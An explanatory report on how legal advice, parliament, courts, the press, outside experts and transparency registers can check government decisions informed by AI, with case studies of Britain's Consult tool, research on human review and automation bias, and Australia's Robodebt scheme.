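# Institutional Checks on Government Decisions Informed by AI

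## What an AI-informed decision is and who can check it

Governments have long used computers to keep records and calculate payments. More recently, officials have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to search for facts, read documents, estimate risks and write text, and the results inform decisions about visas, benefits, grants and legislation. An AI-informed decision is one that a person or public body formally makes, based partly on an AI system's output. Institutional checks allow lawyers, parliaments, courts, journalists, outside experts and the public to examine such decisions and, in some cases, stop or undo them. Most of these checks predate AI and were designed with human officials in mind.

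The practice is spreading. In *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to British government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales cited a 2024 survey by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending. The survey found that few government bodies had yet deployed AI widely, but 70% were piloting it or planning to use it.

### Informed and automated decisions

In a fully automated decision, software produces a result that takes effect without anyone considering the individual case. In an AI-informed decision, the final decision-maker (the person or body that the law makes responsible) still has to decide. Lawyers often describe the difference by the human's position relative to a "loop". Sales distinguishes a human "in the loop", who actively decides with AI as an aid, from one "out of the loop" and one "over the loop", who supervises the system but takes no part in individual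 cases.

Official documents tend to blur the distinction between automated decisions and decisions people make with the help of AI. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025), a work plan from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, uses "automated decision making" for public decisions that involve algorithms or AI, with varying degrees of human input. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) applies the term even to technology that only assists a decision-maker. A document about "automated" decisions may therefore concern an official who read a machine-generated summary before signing a letter. This distinction matters in European data protection law, which gives people special rights against certain decisions based solely on automated processing.

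Some of the systems at issue are simple automation rather than AI, such as a computerised decision tree that presents an official with fixed questions. Many AI systems learn patterns from data and give answers that their programmers could not have predicted. Both kinds of system can lead an official to the same wrong decision, and the same law usually applies.

AI enters decisions in four main ways, and one tool may combine several of them:

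- It finds facts. French tax authorities run image recognition over aerial photographs to spot swimming pools that owners have not declared. A mistake puts a false fact on someone's file.
- It summarises files. At its peak 5,330 British officials used a government tool called Redbox to condense long documents and draft briefing notes, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Here the danger lies mostly in what the summary leaves out.
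- It scores or sorts cases. Sales gives the example of a Home Office tool that assigned risk ratings to visa applications, and of an algorithm that helped the benefits ministry choose which claims to investigate.
- It drafts reasons. The US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write supporting text for new regulations, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation*, recounts from reporting by the news organisation ProPublica. A draft of this kind can read well without matching the reasons for which the officials acted.

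### An example: sorting 50,000 responses

The British government's Consult tool both sorts and summarises responses to public consultations, of which the government runs around 600 a year. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), a report by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool, describes three steps. The software proposes a list of themes from the answers to each question. The policy team edits and approves the list. A large language model (an AI system that processes and produces text) then assigns themes to every response, and a dashboard shows how often each theme came up.

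The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales for the government, received 50,114 responses to a call for evidence. According to the UK government, an AI tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours, at a cost of £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Checking every response in that time would have left less than two seconds for each. The Commission states that the comparison with human reviewers covered a sample.

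By the Commission's account, Consult also had a narrower role than a reader might assume from the headline figure. About 48,000 of the responses came through campaigns by advocacy groups, which used their own surveys and templates. Fixed-choice answers needed only counting, and the Commission used Consult to help find themes in free text. Policy experts read each of the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities.

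The UK government reported that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These figures are not quite comparable because Consult had two chances to match. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one, gives a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other. Consult did at least as well as the experts on this measure, but the difference was smaller than the percentages suggest.

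In a larger test, 125 reviewers checked Consult's theme labels for a consultation about disability benefits. The Incubator for AI found that they added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498, so the tool was more likely to miss themes than to apply wrong ones. These corrections barely changed the ranking of the common themes. However, the reviewers saw Consult's labels before deciding on their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with the tool.

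The themes fed into the Commission's recommendations, to which ministers had to respond. The UK government later credited the tool with helping to speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. Yet *Consult*, the entry for the tool that the science ministry (DSIT) published in a public register, states that the tool "makes no decisions". Both statements can be true, because ministers made the decision, but the recommendations they relied on rested partly on a summary that a model had helped to make.

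### Six checks and their powers

Six kinds of check can bear on such a decision. In Britain their formal powers are very uneven.

| Check | Who can start it | What it can compel | When it acts | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice inside government | Officials and ministers | Nothing | Mostly before the decision, and again if someone sues | The decision, if the decision-maker accepts the advice |
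| Parliament | Members and committees | Ministerial answers, witnesses, documents | At any stage, most often after | The law itself; a committee can only recommend |
| Courts | Anyone with a sufficient interest | The relevant facts, and obedience to orders | Usually after | The decision, which a court can cancel |
| Press | Any journalist or editor | Nothing, apart from documents under freedom of information law | Usually after | Nothing directly |
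| Independent experts | The experts, or a body that appoints them | Nothing on their own authority | Before, during or after | Nothing directly; others act on their findings |
| Published criteria | The government, sometimes under a duty | Disclosure by the bodies that the duty covers | Before use, if officials publish in time | The standard against which others judge the decision |

Government lawyers estimate how likely a legal challenge is, how likely it is to succeed and how much it would harm the policy. The Government Legal Department's *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), a guide for civil servants, includes a checklist of 24 questions, starting with where the power to make the decision comes from and what its limits are. The lawyers advise the minister or official who makes the decision. Their advice normally stays confidential, so outsiders seldom learn whether anyone asked for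 it or followed it.

Parliamentary scrutiny ranges from a single written question to an inquiry, in which legislators call witnesses and ask for documents. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *AI And Public Law* (2025) describes an inquiry into AI, opened by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, that covers privacy, discrimination and remedies. A written question can bring out useful facts with little effort. In reply to one, the minister Feryal Clark (2025, *Public Sector*) said that all ministries, and the public agencies that deal with citizens, must use Britain's transparency register, a public list of the algorithms and AI systems that government bodies use. The requirement applies to any tool that significantly influences decisions or interacts directly with the public. These bodies had published more than 70 records by July 2025.

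That register is the main British form of published criteria, though "criteria" can also mean the rules, weights or instructions a particular system uses to sort cases. The duty has exceptions, and the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* provides a framework for them. DSIT did not publish Consult's entry until 14 May 2025, three weeks after the water call for evidence had closed. The entry is detailed, though. It names the model (OpenAI's GPT-4o), lists the processing steps and acknowledges legal concerns about "the need for all responses to be appropriately read and considered".

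Journalists depend on sources, interviews and freedom of information requests, which anyone can make for documents the government holds. They can also embarrass the government. Ministers announced the duty to publish in February 2024, and late that year the *Guardian* got the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, to concede that departments had neglected it. Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government* reports that Kyle told the newspaper the public sector "hasn’t taken seriously enough" the need for openness about algorithms, and that his department promised new register entries shortly.

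Independent experts include academics, auditors, charities and specialists called by a court or committee. The Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* describes the charity's unofficial register of algorithms in administrative decisions, which held 55 tools in 2025. How much experts can test depends on their access. Consult's developers have published its code, so anyone with the skill can inspect it, but a supplier who claims commercial secrecy can leave outsiders knowing little more than the product's name.

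Of the six, only courts can cancel a decision against the government's will. They do so through judicial review, which examines whether a public decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. The claimant must have a "sufficient interest" in the matter, a test that LexisNexis says courts apply generously, and must normally act promptly and within three months. According to *The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), the claimant files a claim, the public body responds, and a judge decides whether to give permission for the case to proceed to a full hearing.

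British judges in these cases rarely hear witnesses in person or order the government to hand over documents. They rely on the duty of candour, which obliges a public body to tell the court the relevant facts, including those that hurt its case. American courts work from the administrative record, the materials the decision-makers considered. Some US lawsuits also reach discovery, the stage at which parties must hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

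If the claimant wins, the court usually "quashes" the decision, which means the law treats it as never made. The judge normally sends the case back to the same public body rather than making a new decision, and that body may lawfully reach the same result if it corrects the error. A court can also forbid an action, order one, or declare what the law is.

### The grounds on which courts strike decisions down

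The Law Commission notes that no specific legal framework governs automated decision-making by the British state. Claimants therefore rely on the general grounds of judicial review, which judges developed for human officials.

**No legal power.** A public body may do only what the law allows, and only for the purpose for which Parliament gave the power. The Government Legal Department cites a case in which a council refused a law firm a new office tenancy because the firm had brought injury claims against it. The court quashed the refusal because the council could not use its power to let property as a punishment. Also, only the person to whom Parliament gave a discretion may exercise it. Courts have faulted a Home Secretary for acting as a "rubber stamp" on the advice of others, and Sales expects similar reasoning to apply to officials who defer to an algorithm. He thinks using AI could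 be lawful where the human exercises meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the outcome, and has considered all the relevant data.

**Irrelevant factors.** Decision-makers must consider what the law makes relevant and ignore what it rules out. This ground is closely relevant to AI summaries because courts have already decided how far a minister may rely on a summary written by a person. The Court of Appeal upheld a minister's ban on a herbal substance even though the minister had not seen an expert's full objections. The judges accepted that ministers need not read every paper, provided that the summary contains the material facts. An AI summary that omitted a material fact would presumably fail the same test.

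A decision-maker who weighed the right factors can still lose in court if the result was irrational, but the threshold is very high. One rare successful challenge was to a fixed calculation rule, rather than AI, in Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. When claimants' monthly payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, the rule could treat them as having earned two salaries in one month and none in the next, so their benefits rose and fell. The Court of Appeal held that no reasonable minister would have left the problem unsolved.

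**No adequate reasons.** English law imposes no general duty to give reasons for a decision to the people it affects. The duty arises where a statute or fairness requires it. Where it applies, judges want the reasoning that led to the decision, and Sales notes that they strongly resist new justifications that officials produce after a challenge. Text that an AI system writes to support a conclusion already reached is open to the same suspicion.

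**Unfair procedure.** Fairness generally requires an unbiased decision-maker and a chance for the affected person to put their case. People can hardly answer a risk score if they do not know it counted against them. Where the government consults the public, claimants can also challenge whether the consultation was adequate, so how a tool like Consult handles responses is a legal question as well as a technical one. In the United States, a judge can set aside a regulation as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency skipped required steps. The policy scholar Philip Wallach raised this risk with Stokel-Walker when discussing rules drafted with AI.

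The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination and requires British public bodies to consider how their decisions affect equality. A system that learns from past data can pick up a pattern that disadvantages one group, and Sales points out that this may not be visible until the system has handled many cases. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the Home Office's visa tool, calling its algorithm racist, and in 2020 the ministry agreed to stop using it.

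## Why a human making the final decision may not be enough

The usual safeguard for decisions informed by AI is to have an official make the final decision. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes human review as the default answer in American policy, from the White House's national framework for AI to new state legislation. The European Union's AI Act is more specific about the reviewers. According to *Judges-in-the-loop* (2026), it requires institutions that use high-risk systems to ensure that the people overseeing those systems have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

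The case for checks beyond a human decision-maker begins with the claim that governments owe people reasons that a responsible person can defend. An AI system that makes a mistake will often repeat it across many cases, and the official who relies on its output may be unable to spot the mistake or unwilling to challenge it. An official who has already decided what to do can also use the output as a pretext. If these claims hold, someone not involved in the decision needs the power to examine it, even where most officials are conscientious.

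### Reasons that someone can defend

In *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone (2026) argues that courts and agencies must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI, and that AI sometimes makes this harder. His example is the Dutch tax authority, which used a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims for possible fraud. Civil servants reviewed the flagged claims but had no information about why the system had given them high scores. An official in that position can tell a parent that the computer flagged the claim but cannot give the grounds for suspicion, because nobody in the office knows them.

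The problem is also constitutional. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) starts from the premise that the legitimacy of government agencies rests on faith in their expertise, which is why legislators delegate power to them. An agency that relies on a system its own staff cannot explain has a weaker claim to that power.

Generative AI complicates the demand that officials give reasons for their decisions, because it can write those reasons. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, Pasquale (2025) discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google AI service in appeals over unemployment benefits. The tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. The department expected the time per ruling to fall from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation and sign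 it if they agreed. A referee who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. This safeguard depends on referees being willing to disagree, but the process makes disagreeing much more work than agreeing.

A further appeal may not correct a referee's mistake. A Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's, according to experts whom Pasquale cites from press coverage. If the AI was wrong about a witness's credibility and the referee signed without checking, the court might have to leave the finding in place.

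Pasquale argues that a human must think through a decision as well as sign it. He finds support in *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about land that Aboriginal women considered sacred. A statute required the minister to consider representations from the public, but he relied on a summary of key ones. The judges held that this was not enough. Staff could help the minister find out what the documents contained, but he had to evaluate them himself. Justice Kiefel wrote that a minister who reads only a summary considers "someone else's view" of the representations. The English judges in the herbal substance case, however, accepted a summary that contained the material facts. Whether an official can lawfully rely on an AI summary might therefore depend on the statute.

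Pasquale accepts that his principle has limits. A red-light camera ticket or an automated decision on a fishing licence doesn't need a reasoned opinion, as long as the person can appeal to a human. He also doubts that a minister must read every page in a case with more than 700 pages of submissions, though he thinks the minister should personally consider the core arguments. It is difficult to prove afterwards whether an official thought about a decision. Pasquale cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who considered "thoughtfulness audits" to detect rubber-stamping but had reservations about their cost and how to define the offence.

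Pasquale bases part of his case on the claim that generative AI merely predicts the next word and cannot appreciate a claimant's situation. This claim is disputable, but his legal argument does not depend on it, because if Parliament gave a decision to the minister, a machine would be the wrong decision-maker however well it reasoned.

Some scholars deny that people are owed a human's reasons. Cox (2026) describes their position as the "Better Decision Argument", which holds that people have a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Cox also doubts arguments that rest on explanation, because human judges sometimes do not know what they ought to do. This is a fair objection to an idealised picture of human judgment. But outside checks are still needed, because somebody has to establish which decisions are better, and the agency that bought the system has an interest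 in the answer.

An explanation also doesn't always help the person who receives it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) analyses 168 legal cases involving algorithmic decisions and argues that people also need access to the evidence. Someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 cannot verify the score, test what would have changed it or produce evidence against it. An official who saw only the same number is in much the same position, but a court may be able to demand the data behind it.

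### Whether reviewers catch AI errors

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded from existing research that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies prescribe. He also thought the policies did harm, because they made faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto front-line staff. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm.

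Much of this work is driven by fear of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made decisions about teachers' employment using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other information in the file gave them reason to doubt the prediction. In the first experiment, the 605 participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, confirmed this result but also found that people were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

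The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place soon after the scandal over childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the publicity had made officials more alert to discrimination. These results count against the idea that people are especially inclined to defer to computers. They are less reassuring about human review in general, because people who defer to a machine only as much as to a human expert can still defer too much.

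Two studies of real officials give more support to human review. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls to a child welfare hotline with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had caused the system to display some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

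In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Eli Ben-Michael, D. James Greiner and colleagues reported a randomised trial in a Wisconsin court. A judge deciding whether to require cash bail saw recommendations from a risk assessment in a randomly chosen subset of nearly 1,900 cases. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, but following them automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made with or without them. The trial tested a simple scoring formula with one judge, so the result may not carry over to stronger systems or other judges.

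Neither of those tools used a language model. Language models are a harder test of human judgment because they supply a fluent argument along with the answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. People solved puzzles in which the intuitive answer is wrong, and they could consult an AI assistant whose correctness the researchers secretly controlled. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong, compared with people who had no assistant. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their performance but did not eliminate the effect.

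Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, uses Shaw and Nave's phrase "cognitive surrender" for students who rely on language models and fail to develop skills in research, writing and critical thinking. If that worry is justified, it also applies to future officials, because someone who has never learned to assess a benefits claim unaided will struggle to correct a model's assessment.

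An experiment with doctors in Pakistan suggests that training professionals to use AI is not enough to stop its errors from misleading them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73% on average, against 85% for the doctors who saw recommendations without planted errors. The study was small, and the errors were far more frequent than they would be in an official's ordinary work, though rarer errors are probably harder to stay alert for.

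People can also rely on AI too little. In *Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that people using decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they ignore the AI's advice when it would help them most. He concludes that decision-makers who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to defer to the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, offers some support for his pessimism. On average, humans working with AI did better than humans alone, but worse than the better of humans alone or AI alone. The combination tended to beat both only where humans alone did better than AI alone.

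Human review sometimes works, and the studies suggest when. The hotline staff had independent information about the family and the authority to act on it. The Dutch tax officials did not know why the system had flagged a claim, and Nevada's referees would have had about five minutes. A law that only requires a human to make the final decision does not distinguish between these situations. Himmelreich's proposal would avoid this problem by removing the human's discretion, but it would make outside checks more important because nobody inside the agency would be looking for errors in individual cases.

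### How 500 errors become 15 appeals

An official who makes a mistake usually affects only their own cases, and a colleague may decide differently. When a whole agency uses one model, a mistake in the model affects cases across the agency. An invented example shows how such a mistake could go unnoticed. Suppose an agency uses AI to recommend decisions on 10,000 benefit claims, and the system gets 5% of them wrong. An official reviews every recommendation and catches 40% of the errors, and 5% of the people affected by the remaining errors appeal.

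| Stage | Calculation | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 5% of 10,000 | 500 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 40% of 500 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions that take effect | 500 − 200 | 300 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 5% of 300 | 15 |

Fifteen appeals in a year is little more than one a month. If several tribunal members share them, each may see only two or three, mixed in with appeals from people the agency was right to refuse. A tribunal member who finds an error will correct that decision and move on. Nothing in the process requires anyone to notice that the 15 cases have a common cause, and the other 285 people get no remedy. The agency can truthfully report that a human reviewed every case and that very few people appealed successfully.

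Better review reduces the harm but also makes the fault harder to notice. If the official caught 80% of the errors instead of 40%, only 100 wrong decisions would remain, and the same appeal rate would produce five appeals. A low number of appeals could therefore mean that the system is accurate, that the reviewers are good, or that most people affected do not know that anything went wrong.

An audit would be more informative. If 300 of the 10,000 final decisions are wrong, an auditor who carefully rechecks 500 chosen at random would expect to find about 15 of the errors, the same number as the appeals produced. But the auditor also knows the sample size, and can therefore estimate that about 3% of all the decisions are wrong. If the 15 cases have something in common, such as an unusual work history, the auditor has a good chance of noticing because one person has all the files. Outside checks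 of this kind take time and may slow the use of capable systems, and proposals to redesign them have to address that objection. But once someone finds a fault in a shared system, correcting it can help everyone, which is an advantage over retraining hundreds of officials.

The appeal rate is the number in the example most likely to change. Language models make appeals easier to write, and Boughey reports that these models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. More appeals could reveal a pattern sooner, but they could also leave each tribunal member with less time to look for one.

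### AI output as cover

An official may also use AI dishonestly, to justify a decision they have already made. Someone who wants to cut a programme can ask a model to find problems with it, adjust the instructions until it gives the answer they want, and present the result as impartial analysis. Human review offers no protection here because the reviewer is the person misusing the tool.

*AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026), an opinion piece in the Australian outlet The Point, contends that this kind of everyday danger is more immediate than AI systems acting on their own initiative. AI does not need to be very intelligent to serve as an excuse for secretive or careless decisions. The language governments use can help excuse them too. Dooling warns in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* that AI vocabulary sometimes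 distracts from what is happening. "Human in the loop" can describe an official who spent a day on a file or one who clicked a button. A signature can be equally uninformative, as it was on the letters that cancelled US humanities grants in 2025.

American law has a rule that ought to catch such cases. The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence* explains that courts must reject agency decisions that rest on hunches or overconfident speculation. Pasquale quotes the leading case, which requires an agency to "articulate a satisfactory explanation" that connects the facts to the choice. But a language model can produce a satisfactory-looking explanation for almost any choice, so a court that reads only the final text may find nothing wrong. To discover that the decision came first, someone has to see the instructions given to the model, the earlier drafts and the dates,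 or question the people involved under oath. An official with something to hide will not volunteer this evidence, so a body with the power to compel disclosure has to obtain it, or someone has to leak it.

In Britain and Australia, people can also challenge a decision under the rule against fettering discretion, which makes it unlawful for an official to follow a fixed policy or a machine without considering the individual case. Pasquale, drawing on the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng, notes that US law has no equivalent. Even where the rule exists, the claimant has to prove that the official did not really consider the case, which is easier if the official left records.

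### The case for judicial review

The legal scholar Sonia Katyal (2022) argues in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* that AI decisions need judicial review. Her argument depends little on judges' technical skill. Few judges can evaluate a statistical model, so courts are not the obvious place to correct technical errors. The essay predates the wide use of chatbots and concerns scoring and prediction systems.

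Katyal begins with the 1938 US Supreme Court case *Carolene Products*. In a footnote, Justice Harlan Stone suggested that courts should normally trust legislators on economic matters but look more closely at laws that target "discrete and insular minorities". Such groups cannot protect themselves through ordinary politics if the majority is prejudiced against them. The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely later developed this into a general theory, in which the political process fails in two ways. Those in power may block political change to keep others out, or a majority may let everyone vote and still systematically disadvantage a minority. Ely thought judges should step in in either situation to make sure that the minority's interests count.

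Katyal sees a similar failure in AI. A system learns from data about past decisions, and the data may leave out some groups or record discrimination against them. The people affected had no say in collecting the data or designing the model. The system can preserve an old inequality indefinitely because its predictions depend on the past being a good guide to the future. She therefore wants a reviewer who is institutionally separate from the system and can represent the people it disadvantages.

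One of her examples is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a child welfare system in Pennsylvania that was also the subject of the hotline study. Callers reported Black families more often, sometimes over events as minor as a missed doctor's appointment, so these families were likely overrepresented in the data. Staff could notice when a fault made one family's score look odd beside its file, but they could not have learned from a single file that the scores for a whole group were too high. This is a stronger argument for outside review than the fact that humans make mistakes, because even an excellent reviewer would miss the problem when looking at one case at a time.

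Two lawsuits show how courts can check decisions informed by algorithms. In Houston, a school district assessed its teachers with a proprietary statistical system, and twelve of them lost their jobs with little explanation. Experts who had access to the code concluded that teachers could not meaningfully verify their scores. The court sided with the teachers on due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, and the parties settled a few months later. In West Virginia, a contractor's algorithm cut a disabled woman's annual support under Medicaid, a public health programme, from $130,000 to $72,000, so she could no longer stay in her family home. The court found that the contractor had not disclosed the factors in the algorithm or explained why her support in particular was cut. Both courts asked whether the people affected had a fair chance to challenge the results, a question courts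 have long experience in answering, and did not need to determine whether the results were correct.

Katyal acknowledges serious obstacles to lawsuits. Companies claim trade secrecy over their products, people may never learn that a biased system judged them, and it is hard to prove that anyone intended to discriminate when a model produces unequal results by itself. Where lawsuits are impractical, she proposes independent bodies that would work somewhat like courts. Her model for them, the impact assessments that European data protection law requires for high-risk uses of personal data, is less convincing. She compares the organisation that writes the assessment to a judge, but that organisation is the one that decided to use the data, so in practice it assesses its own project.

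Judges are also starting to use AI, which may make their review less independent. Pasquale recounts that staff of two US federal judges used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants. Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks argue that the debate has focused on whether AI constrains judges' discretion and has largely overlooked how it affects what judges perceive in a case (Legal Theory Blog, *van Domselaar & Banks on Loss of Judicial Sight*, 2026). A judge who reads an AI summary of a challenge to an AI-informed decision might miss the same fact that the official missed.

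## How Australia's Robodebt scheme survived legal advice and tribunal rulings

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that unlawfully demanded repayment of welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019. Its software used arithmetic and fixed rules rather than AI, and the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme called the system "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The case shows what can happen when officials ignore legal review. Government lawyers identified the problem before the scheme began, and tribunal members ruled against it hundreds of times, yet it ran for more than four years. The flaw was also easy to explain, whereas a comparable flaw in a system that learns from data would be harder to find and prove.

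Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. The Department of Human Services (DHS) designed it and paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink. The Department of Social Services (DSS) handled welfare policy and the legislation behind it. Much of the public evidence about their dealings comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, which published its *Report* in 2023.

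### How income averaging created false debts

Under Australian law, benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office knew only the total an employer had paid the person over a longer period, often a year. Robodebt's software used a method called income averaging, which divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's actual income.

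Suppose someone earns A$13,000 from July to December, at A$1,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June. They truthfully report earning nothing while on benefits. If the employer's record covers the whole tax year, the software divides A$13,000 by 26 fortnights and gets A$500 for each one.

| Period | Actual earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight | On benefits? |
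|---|---|---|---|
| July to December (13 fortnights) | A$1,000 | A$500 | No |
| January to June (13 fortnights) | A$0 | A$500 | Yes |

The person now appears to have hidden A$500 of income in each of 13 fortnights. Under a simplified version of the real rule, benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. A 10% penalty, which DHS routinely added, brings the demand to A$2,860, even though the person owes nothing.

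Averaging gives the right answer only if someone earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained in an article for Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

For years before Robodebt, DHS had compared its records with tax data, and its staff had treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They chose about 20,000 files a year that showed the strongest signs of overpayment, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, required employers to provide detailed pay records. Robodebt covered 866,857 mismatches from three tax years and made recipients disprove the debts themselves. Some had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

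If a person did not reply, the software averaged their income. Many never saw the letter because DHS had sent it to an old address, and in trials in 2015 only about 40% of people made contact. Others logged on and confirmed that the annual total was correct, without any warning that the system would average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

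A human in the loop would not have fixed this, because even a conscientious official would have produced unlawful debts by applying an unlawful formula. DHS staff handled the 2015 trials manually, and they too relied on the tax data when people didn't respond.

### How officials set aside the 2014 legal advice

DHS first raised income averaging with DSS in late 2014, and DSS asked its in-house lawyers about it. They advised that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income, so averaging might be inconsistent with it. Separate policy advice warned that the resulting debts could be wrong.

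In a February 2015 briefing, DHS relayed this advice to Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, telling him that DSS believed the plan needed new legislation. Morrison agreed on 20 February that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary legal changes. By 3 March, they had a draft proposal for Cabinet stating that no legislation was required. The draft did not mention averaging and falsely stated that officials would assess income in the same way as before. Cabinet's budget committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

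Senior DSS officials later said that DHS had adjusted the process after the 2014 advice by giving people a chance to correct the tax data, and that this had satisfied DSS. The Commission found that the plan had always given people this chance. It also noted that the number of reviews had not changed and that the expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. In its view, nobody closely involved could have believed that averaging had been dropped. Morrison testified that officials had told him averaging was an established practice when a recipient did not respond and there was no other evidence. The Commission rejected this as untrue, although a later investigation cleared him of corrupt conduct.

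Leaving out the legal advice also kept the issue away from parliament. A bill to authorise averaging would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and the Commission thought it would certainly have met opposition.

Lawyers raised the problem again once the scheme became controversial. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) describes evidence from Mark Gladman, a DHS lawyer, who told a colleague in January 2017 that the arguments for averaging were "weak". He urged the department to get advice quickly from the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal practice. That month, one of DSS's own lawyers advised in a new opinion that DHS could use averaged income "as a last resort" if a person had failed to provide information. The opinion cited no statute or case, and the Commission found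 that the lawyer had written it under pressure.

The "last resort" argument was the departments' best defence, because people should not be able to escape a genuine debt by ignoring letters. But an unanswered letter is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. DHS also had legal powers to obtain pay records from employers, and had used them before Robodebt. Using them hundreds of thousands of times would have cost much of the money the scheme was meant to save.

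The Commission severely criticised the in-house lawyers, finding their teams "compromised" (Neilson, 2023, *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*). Their position was difficult because they worked for the departments whose plans they had to assess. An official who disliked one confidential opinion could ask for another, and nobody outside would know that the first existed.

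### Why hundreds of tribunal rulings changed so little

People could appeal against a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reconsidered government decisions and could replace them. Appealing was hard because the debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated. The tribunal still rejected debts based on averaging in 431 cases from 2016 onwards, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. It accepted averaging in another 114 decisions, but the Commission found that in those decisions the tribunal had not considered the legal provisions that might have made averaging unlawful.

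In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that the method was unlawful. He ruled the same way four more times that year. Carney and others found the common cause of the wrong debts, unlike the tribunal members in the earlier invented example, but they could correct it only in the case in front of them.

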